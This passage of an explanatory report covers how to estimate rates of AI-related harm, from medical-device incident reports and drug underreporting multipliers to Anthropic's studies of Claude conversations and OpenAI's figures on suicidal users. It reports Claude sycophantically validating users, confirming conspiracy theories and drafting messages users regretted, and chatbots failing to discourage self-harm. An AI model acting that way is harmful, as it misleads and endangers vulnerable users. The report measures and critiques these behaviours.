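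Most AI devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for 52 of the 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, or 5.8%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a similar share, 5.2%, for devices cleared by July 2023, and reports that this is lower than for devices without AI that took the same route to market.

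That comparison would look the same whether AI devices were unusually safe, hospitals used them less, or their errors were harder to notice. Ren and colleagues' data give some reason to suspect missing reports. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 (about two thirds) had no matching report in MAUDE, so a search of MAUDE alone would have given no warning about them. Some of those recalls may have fixed flaws that had not yet led to a reportable event, and a search by device name can miss reports.

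### Whether the AI was at fault

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports, 857 were malfunctions, 84 were injuries and two were deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and in both reports the family or the company said the device had not caused the death. One "injury" followed a heart scan analysis that had wrongly cleared a patient, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

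Even when a device did fail, the record may not show which part failed. The standard problem codes that Ren and colleagues used put AI systems and ordinary programs in a single software category. Nearly a quarter of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices are imaging systems such as CT and ultrasound scanners, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The AI in these scanners typically sharpens the image or helps position the patient, so a report about one may concern a part unrelated to the AI, such as a faulty cable.

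Nobody seems to have measured how often readers can tell from a report that the AI was at fault, but two counts give a rough idea. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 reports, in which the problem was in acquiring the data the AI needed in 82% of cases and in the device, including its algorithms, in 11%. Neither figure is the share of harms that AI caused, because a software fault may not involve AI and a surgeon misled by an algorithm may not know it.

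The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters found that the FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in the four years after. At least ten of the later reports described injuries, including two strokes. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the reports do not establish a cause. Without the number of operations, nobody can calculate how much of the increase came from wider use. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries.

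Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) conclude in *From model failure to system harm* that the literature contains no single estimate of AI-related harm in health care with a denominator. The reports show that AI devices are sometimes involved in injuries but cannot show how often.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Researchers have measured underreporting much more thoroughly for drugs. The classic review, by Hazell and Shakir (2006), covers studies of spontaneous reporting, in which doctors and others voluntarily report suspected reactions. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises the results. The review found 37 studies from 12 countries, with 43 estimates of the share of detected reactions that nobody had reported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%.

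To calculate such a share, researchers need a count of reactions that doesn't depend on reports. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the studies got this count from monitoring in hospitals and general practices. Researchers looked for reactions among patients, then checked how many had reached the reporting system. Since monitoring also misses some reactions, the true rate of underreporting may be higher.

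If a share u of harms goes unreported, the total number of harms is the number of reports multiplied by 1/(1 − u). The table shows how much that multiplier varies.

| Estimate | Share reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell and Shakir, median | 6% | 17 |
| Hazell and Shakir, lower end of the middle half | 2% | 50 |
| Hazell and Shakir, upper end of the middle half | 18% | 5.6 |
| Hazell and Shakir, median for specific serious reactions to specific drugs | 15% | 6.7 |
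| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% | 25 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 72% | 1.4 |

The last two rows come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches, so doctors can hardly overlook it. Yet of 674 episodes in Canada over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At the Australian centre, 81 patients had severe skin reactions, and doctors had reported the reactions for 72% of them. Severity alone evidently does not determine whether a harm gets reported.

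The multiplier is also very sensitive when underreporting is high. For the same number of reports, underreporting of 98% implies nine times as many harms as underreporting of 82%.

### Following patients and reading their records

The most direct way to measure underreporting is to follow a sample of patients and ask each about harm. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, did this for a glaucoma treatment and a brand of artificial tears. They calculated reactions per 10,000 daily doses twice, once from spontaneous reports and doses sold, and once from active follow-up and doses used. For example, if follow-up found 20 reactions per 10,000 doses and spontaneous reports gave one, the reporting rate would be 5%.

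Close follow-up is expensive, so samples tend to be small and may contain no cases of a rare harm. Chart review costs less. Trained reviewers read a random sample of patient records for signs of harm, then check which of those harms appear in the reporting system. But reviewers can find only what someone wrote down, and most hospital records don't show whether AI influenced a decision.

Researchers in Kenya have used similar methods to study a language model that gives advice in primary-care clinics. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in 16 clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the recommendation appeared in the final documentation. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure rates at 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the researchers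 attributed to the AI.

Neither result depended on anyone filing a report. The first measures hazards and the second measures harm, so they don't conflict. But the trial can't rule out rare injuries. If about half of the patients were treated with the AI's help, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,600 for the rate of serious harm among them.

### Estimating a total from two lists

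Capture-recapture estimates a total without new patients or a complete count. Ecologists developed it for animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

Two lists of harms can serve as the two catches. Suppose that N harms occurred, that the first list contains n₁ of them and the second n₂, and that m harms are on both. The second list caught a share m/n₁ of the harms on the first list. If it caught the same share of all harms, then

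m/n₁ = n₂/N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a hospital's incident system has 200 reports, a patient hotline has 150, and 30 events appear in both. The hotline caught 30 of the hospital's 200 events, or 15%. If its 150 reports are also 15% of all events, there were 1,000 events in total. The two lists together contain 320 different events (200 + 150 − 30), so both missed the other 680. Because the overlap is only 30 events, chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain, with a range of roughly 700 to 1,300.

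The formula assumes that both lists cover the same kind of event in the same place and period, that every entry is real, and that entries for the same event are matched correctly. If the hospital and the hotline describe ten of the 30 shared events so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the measured overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 1,500.

The hardest assumption to meet is that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. A dramatic injury may prompt a nurse to file a report and the family to call the hotline, while a subtle one prompts neither. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

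Ren and colleagues' data allow a rough capture-recapture estimate, though they did not make one themselves. They found 52 AI devices with reports in MAUDE and 41 with safety notices on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. Sixteen devices were on both lists, and 77 were on at least one. The formula gives 52 × 41 / 16, or about 133 devices with a problem serious enough for one of these systems.

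Recalls offer a partial check, since 22 of the recalled devices were on neither list. Pairing the recalls with the MAUDE reports gives an estimate of 160 devices, and pairing them with the European notices gives 118. All three estimates are probably too low, because the same manufacturer often files the report, issues the notice and carries out the recall, and because widely sold devices have more chances to appear on every list. The estimates count devices with at least one recorded problem, which can be as minor as a labelling error, and do not measure how many patients were harmed.

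### When both lists follow the news

The same method may not work well for AI incidents, even though several collections cover the same events. The AIID and AIAAIC both rely on media reports, as Dixon and Frase note in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), and so does the OECD monitor. An incident that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering any of the three.

Suppose 1,000 harms occur and the press covers 200 of them. One collection includes 60% of the covered harms (120), and another, compiled independently, includes 50% (100). About 60 harms will appear in both. The formula gives 120 × 100 / 60 = 200, which is the correct number of harms in the news but leaves out the other 800. Adding a third news-based collection would not help, because it would draw from the same 200.

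Better editing would not solve this either. If both collections included every harm the press covered, they would have the same 200 entries, and the estimate would still be 200. The complete overlap would suggest that no harms were missing, even if the press had missed many. To estimate the harms the press did not cover, researchers would need a second list that does not depend on the press, such as insurance claims, complaints to a regulator or hospital records.

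### Why a fixed multiplier fails

A simpler method would be to multiply AI incident counts by 17, based on the drug median. The earlier invented example of robotaxi injuries and wrong credit rejections shows what could happen as a result.

| | Robotaxi injuries | Wrong credit rejections |
|---|---|---|
| True number of harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entries in the database | 200 | 2 |
| Entries × 17 | 3,400 | 34 |

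The corrected count is more than three times the true count for one harm and about 1/29 of the true count for the other. No single multiplier could be right for both, because the correct multiplier is 5 for the first harm and 500 for the second.

Multiplying every count by a fixed factor also leaves comparisons between them as biased as before. Robotaxis would still appear to do a hundred times as much harm as credit models, and a category with no entries, such as children's desensitisation in Jiao and colleagues' collection, would still have none. Nor would multiplying by a constant change the weak correlation between the AIID's monthly count of self-driving incidents and California's official collision count.

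Correcting for underreporting can also leave trends distorted. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) notes that standard corrections assume a constant chance of being reported. That assumption is doubtful even for drugs. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious reactions to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Drugs may have become more dangerous, or doctors more willing to report, and multiplying each year's count by 17 would not show which. A constant reporting rate is even less likely for AI incidents, since press interest in AI has probably changed faster than doctors' habits.

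The factor of 17 is also specific to drug reporting. It compares the number of reactions that researchers found in patients with the number reported to a medicines regulator. Those patients had a prescription on file and were under the care of someone trained to recognise side effects. A rejected job applicant usually has no record that AI was involved and no professional looking for harm. A drug report also normally concerns one patient, while an AIID entry can cover thousands of people or none. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that those who monitor medical AI can learn a great deal from drug safety, while granting that AI is not a drug. The methods for measuring underreporting can be applied to AI, but the rate has to be measured again for each kind of harm.

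Waymo's 32% correction for unreported injury crashes is sounder because the estimate and the police counts it corrects cover the same harm and the same reporting system. The correction does apply a national figure to single cities, but that is a much smaller extrapolation than applying a figure for skin reactions to chatbots.

Where nobody has measured the reporting rate, researchers use more modest methods. Mengesha and colleagues leave the count unscaled and treat it as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes modelling parts of the reporting process, including the delay between an event and its report. Srivastava and Sah recommend giving a range that widens with the share of incidents that may be missing. If a database holds 100 harms and between 80% and 98% go unreported, the total is between 500 and 5,000. That range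 reflects what is known, but it may be too wide to settle an argument about the low-risk share. To narrow it, Srivastava and Sah suggest working with the organisations that use AI and analysing their internal audit data, instead of relying only on public databases.

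## A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Chatbot companies already hold internal data on how people use their systems, known as usage telemetry. They can calculate a base rate from it by counting the conversations with a certain problem and dividing by the total number of conversations. Anthropic has used this data to estimate how often its chatbot, Claude, risks misleading users.

### How Clio turns conversations into a rate

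Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for such studies. It works in four steps:

1. An analyst draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A language model reads each conversation and labels it, for example by topic or by how harmful it seems. It also writes a short summary that leaves out private details.
3. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
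4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few users or conversations. A model describes the remaining clusters, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

The analyst sees only descriptions and totals, so nobody has to read the original chats. In safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations.

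The second step produces the rate, which is the number of conversations with a label divided by the number sampled. The clusters then show what the labelled conversations have in common. The minimum cluster size doesn't change the overall rate, but it can hide a rare pattern, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT similarly gave results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If a company reported only groups of 100 or more flagged conversations, a problem that occurs in 1 in 6,000 chats would show up only in categories with about 600,000 chats or more.

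Clio is cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations by Tamkin and colleagues' estimate. It is also fairly accurate for common topics. It identified the right broad topic for 94% of 19,476 invented chats, and for 84% of a similar set about harmful topics.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this approach to 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a chat could "disempower" a user. Anthropic illustrates them with a person who is deciding whether to quit a job:

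- **Reality distortion:** Claude gives the person false ideas about how well they would suit other jobs.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the person starts to put job titles or pay above the creative work they actually care about.
- **Action distortion:** Claude drafts a cover letter that doesn't reflect the person's real motives, and the person sends it as written.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

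A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 conversations (7.35%). The table gives the results as shares of all 1.5 million.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
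| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common of the three at the mild and moderate levels and the least common at the severe level, so even their ranking depends on the severity threshold used.

Sharma and colleagues report that severe disempowerment potential occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which is true of each kind separately. The share of conversations with at least one severe rating depends on how often the kinds occur together, which a commenter asked about on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the study. That share would be about 1 in 700 if the kinds never overlapped and 1 in 1,300 if they overlapped as much as possible.

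The denominator also includes every conversation the first model removed. Of the 110,233 conversations that Opus rated, about 1 in 100 had severe potential for reality distortion.

The remaining conversations are not necessarily low-risk, because the study measured only one family of harms. If Claude writes code with a security hole or helps a fraudster with a phishing email, the conversation counts toward the total but not toward the harmful cases. Another commenter on the forum post asked why the study treated coding help as harmless in this respect. That choice is reasonable for the harms the study measured, but it means that 1 in 1,300 is not Claude's overall rate of harm.

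### Rates by topic

The study also gives rates by topic, which are closer to a base rate for each category of use than anything in the incident databases. These rates are much higher than the severe rates above because they combine moderate and severe potential of any kind. The figures here come from Anthropic's description of its charts. The paper's text gives somewhat lower rates for the top three topics, roughly 8%, 5% and 5%.

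| Topic | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 0.57% | under 8% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | 0.65% | under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 0.34% | under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 0.1% | under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Software development | near 0% | under 0.1% | 40% |

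A conversation can belong to more than one topic, so the shares for all eleven topics add up to more than 100%.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a similar contrast in rates of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept about 639,000 from unique users and identified some 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Using a model to check Claude's answers, they found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy is not itself a harm, but Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion most often arose through sycophantic validation.

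### Why topic shares are not risk shares

Most large studies of chatbot use report only the mix of topics. In OpenAI's 2025 study, practical guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Computer programming made up 4%, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. The same three uses still led in 2026, although OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* sorts Claude conversations by what they produce. Explanations are the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

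A topic's share of the risk depends on how often its chats go wrong as well as how common it is, so these lists of mostly low-risk uses, such as help with an email, don't show that chatbots are mostly harmless. Advice on relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, and OpenAI's researchers called that share fairly small. In Anthropic's guidance study, relationships made up 12% of the chats but a third of the sycophantic ones. Relationship chats had a sycophancy rate of 25%, so they contributed 3 of the 9 sycophantic chats in every 100 guidance chats.

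The mix of topics also determines how far an average rate applies elsewhere. About 40% of Claude conversations involve software development, where the potential for distortion is close to zero. If ChatGPT behaved exactly like Claude on every topic, its overall rate could still differ because programming is a much smaller part of its use. Adjusting for this would require matching categories, which the companies don't have. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also classifies messages, while the Claude studies classify conversations, so a hundred-message conversation about a divorce would count a hundred times in OpenAI's data but only once in the Claude studies.

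The mix of uses changes from day to day, even for a single chatbot. Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A rate measured in one week in December may therefore not hold for the whole year.

### False alarms in a search for rare events

Severe cases are so rare that even a classifier that seems excellent can get their rate badly wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 1,300, a classifier that caught 95% of severe cases but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations would flag more than twice as many conversations as there were severe cases.

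| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,000 | 950 |
| Not severe | 1,299,000 | 1,299 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | 2,249 |

The classifier would flag 1 in 578 conversations, more than twice the true rate, and only 42% of its flags would be correct. False alarms would outnumber real cases because, for every real case, there are 1,299 other conversations that could be wrongly flagged.

Another commenter worried about false positives and guessed that a person reading harmless conversations would misjudge more than 1 in 1,000 of them. The study's classifier did better than that. If it had wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would have reported a rate of about 1 in 1,000 even with no severe cases, and Sharma and colleagues reported 1 in 1,300.

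False alarms could still account for much of the reported figure. If p is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the classifier catches and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f, so p = (r − f) / (s − f)

The next table uses the reported rate of 1 in 1,300 and again assumes that the classifier catches 95% of real cases.

| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | True rate | Flags that are right |
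|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,200 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 87% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 0 | 0% |

The first model made false alarms less likely by removing 93% of the conversations before Opus checked the rest. But if Opus wrongly flagged only about 1% of the remaining 110,233, or about 1,150 conversations, those errors alone would account for the whole result.

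Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's ratings by having one person label 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second figure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, but the severe rate depends on telling them apart. Moderate potential for action distortion is about 50 times as common as severe potential, so if Opus had mistakenly rated just 2% of the moderate cases as severe, that alone would have produced about as many severe cases as the study reports. The study did not measure how often Opus flagged harmless conversations in ordinary use.

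Severe cases were also over-represented among the 50 conversations. This helps to test whether a model recognises them, but leaves few harmless conversations on which to count false alarms. By the rule of three, showing that Opus wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations would take about 30,000 of them without a false alarm. It would take much less work to have people read a random sample of a few hundred flagged conversations and count how many deserved the flag. That would be enough for a useful estimate, although the users would have to agree or Anthropic would have to relax its privacy rules.

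At least one of the seven scales produced false alarms. On that scale, Opus was supposed to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but in the second most common type of conversation it flagged, the users had put themselves in charge and made Claude call them "Master".

The method also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first model discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 1 in 1,300, and Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

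The comparison between topics is more reliable. If Opus wrongly flagged as many as 1% of relationship conversations, a reported rate of 8% would still imply a true rate of about 7.4%. Relationship chats may be easier to misjudge than coding chats, but false alarms would have to be very common to explain such a large gap.

### From potential to actual harm

A high rating for potential identifies a hazard, in the OECD's sense, rather than a harm. Sharma and colleagues also searched the conversations for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), for action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and for value judgments in none.

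Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Signs of these outcomes appeared in roughly one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and in one in fifty with moderate or severe potential for action distortion.

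Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low. Someone who follows bad advice may never return to tell Claude how it went, and someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false. These are good reasons to expect missed cases, but false alarms could still push the rates up. The researchers had only a handful of real examples to use in refining the instructions for this part of the classification.

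It is also uncertain how much of the distortion Claude caused. In most cases of reality distortion, Claude endorsed what the user already suspected and rarely invented the false belief. Some of these users would have reached the same conclusion alone or with a friend's help. To estimate Claude's contribution, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who had used a less agreeable chatbot or none.

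### More flagged chats, and users who like them

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued over several months, and a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump. Personal topics also became more common, although the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

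Better models could even have caused part of the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose 100 rated chats include five with potential for distortion and 50 complaints about broken code. If a new model prevents half of the complaints, 75 rated chats remain, and the share with potential for distortion rises from 5% to 6.7% even though Claude gives advice the same way as before. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude became riskier.

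Rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in about 1% of them in August 2025, about 20 times the rate in the December sample. Part of that gap may reflect a real decline after August, but the gap is still a good reason not to use ratings data to estimate an absolute rate.

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of all rated conversations, and to an even higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on complaints to find this kind of harm would therefore miss many cases, and one that trained its models to win approval might make the problem worse. In a test with 360 invented conversations, Sharma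 and colleagues used a model trained to predict people's preferences to choose among Claude's answers. This barely changed the share of distorting answers.

### One company's data, one chat at a time

The study covers a single company's consumer service. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, and Sharma and colleagues expect their rates to vary substantially. To illustrate the possible scale, they calculate that if Claude's rate of 0.076% applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion.

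The rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people are at risk. If someone has 300 conversations a year and each carries an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of a severe case, they have about a 21% chance of at least one that year. The cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, since Anthropic says they most often involve users who repeatedly seek guidance on personal matters. Those people would then face a much greater risk, including from false beliefs that Claude reinforces over many conversations. Anthropic could measure this by following users over time, but Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation in isolation.

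Anthropic also controlled nearly every part of the measurement. It holds the conversations, and its own models took part in them and judged them. Two of the paper's four authors worked there at the time, and the other two were outside researchers. The company has an interest in reporting a low rate of harm, though it also published findings that reflect badly on its product, such as higher user approval of risky chats. Outsiders can question the categories, but they can't count how many conversations were wrongly flagged because they can't read them.

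Three steps could partly remedy this. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the classifier, so other companies could apply the same scales to their own chatbots. An outside auditor with controlled access could check a random sample of Anthropic's flagged and unflagged conversations. Researchers could also run the classifier on public collections such as WildChat, which contains a million conversations from people given free access to OpenAI's models. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat users often asked for image-generation prompts, and that LMSYS, another public collection, contained many attempts to test a model's limits. These collections would therefore be a poor guide to how often ordinary users run into trouble, but they would work well for measuring how often the classifier is wrong.

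## Suicide and psychosis in chatbot conversations

Anthropic's researchers rated how Claude's answers could affect its users. OpenAI has counted signs of distress among its own users, including suicidal intent, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) and mania. Other researchers have used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users. Psychiatrists have searched hospital records for patients whose psychosis grew worse after they used a chatbot.

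### What OpenAI counted

The figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign of | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A psychotic or manic emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. On that basis, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

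To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, had clinicians review the definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. For suicide, the user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users show more than one kind of distress, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

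OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in how it measures a rare event can greatly alter the result. As in Anthropic's study, false alarms could outnumber real cases, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 1 in 10,000 messages. OpenAI does not report what share of its flags were correct or what share of real cases it caught, so the true number could be well above or below 560,000.

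The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed suicidal intent every week, and about 62 million if a different 1.2 million did each week. Neither extreme is realistic. OpenAI could narrow the range by counting distinct users over a longer period.

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the old rates, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal intent each week. OpenAI does not seem to have published new rates, though it may now have better data for checking the old ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can notify a friend or relative if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. If OpenAI published the share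 of automated flags that the reviewers uphold, outsiders would have some idea of how many are false alarms.

OpenAI's first report on teenage use, from October 2026, measures how long teenagers use ChatGPT, not how distressed they are. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. These heavy users probably matter more here than the average, because many of the suicides in the news involved people who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

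On the day OpenAI published that report, a non-profit released Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which tested the parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen version. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, but the non-profit said some of its accounts had been linked long enough. The test shows that alerts can fail, but it did not measure how often they fail for real teenagers.

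### Distress that users bring with them

OpenAI's shares don't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm. Someone who is already planning suicide and tells ChatGPT about it counts towards the 0.15%, even if the answer persuades them to call a friend. The 1.2 million figure is better understood as the number of people ChatGPT had an opportunity to harm or help in these conversations.

Population rates give a rough idea of how much distress to expect if chatbots had no effect. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1 and 2% say they made a plan. But those shares cover a year, and OpenAI's cover a week. If 1.5% of users make a plan during a year, the weekly share would be about 0.03% if each of them were planning for just one week, and 1.5% if they were planning all year. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, and not everyone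 with a plan tells a chatbot. The figure is therefore compatible with ChatGPT increasing suicidal planning, reducing it or making no difference.

The comparison for psychosis is also inconclusive. Schizophrenia, only one of the psychotic disorders, affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, about four times the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This doesn't mean ChatGPT users are healthier than average, because many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a particular week, and those who do may not reveal them in a chat.

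How ChatGPT answers these users is closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the rate itself. The new rate would be 7% if the old one was 20%, or 0.7% if it was 2%. Assuming one answer for each of the 1.2 million users, that would be 84,000 or 8,400 poor answers a week.

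In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu recounts that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has warned that AI companies tend to publish material that makes them appear to have such problems under control. OpenAI's choice to publish the improvement without the rate fits that pattern, although it also disclosed the user shares, which led to unflattering headlines. Outsiders can test the answers too, and in a study described in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, three versions of ChatGPT all had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers. Like OpenAI's own tests, the study measures how the models respond to selected prompts rather than how often users receive such answers.

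### From weekly users to bad answers

Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's user share with its test results to estimate the number of bad answers in the United States. They begin with a "monitoring question", which has four parts:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages the thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them
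- **Timeframe:** a calendar year

The subject and the opportunity together define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator. Writing down all three prevents an analyst from switching between harms. To answer a question about suicides among teenagers, for example, an analyst would count deaths instead of conversations.

The table follows the estimate from its first month to its last. The monthly figures are calculated from the researchers' inputs.

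| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Of these, users with a relevant conversation (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Relevant conversations per month | 220,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share with an undesired answer | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with an undesired answer per month | 130,000 | 130,000 |

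Mengesha and colleagues got from the first row to the second by taking the 18% of ChatGPT users who are in the United States and scaling up for other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. They filled in missing months by assuming that the number of users grew linearly. Adding up the months gives 2.4 million undesired answers in 4 million relevant conversations in 2024. The 2025 figures are 4 million in 12 million, a higher total but a lower rate per conversation.

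The number of conversations with an undesired answer rose and then fell during 2025, which the yearly totals don't show. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of answers were undesired through July, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. With these inputs, the number rose to roughly 650,000 in July and fell to 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024. The first seven months, when the older model was in use, account for about 80% of the 2025 total. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

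### How far the estimate depends on one percentage

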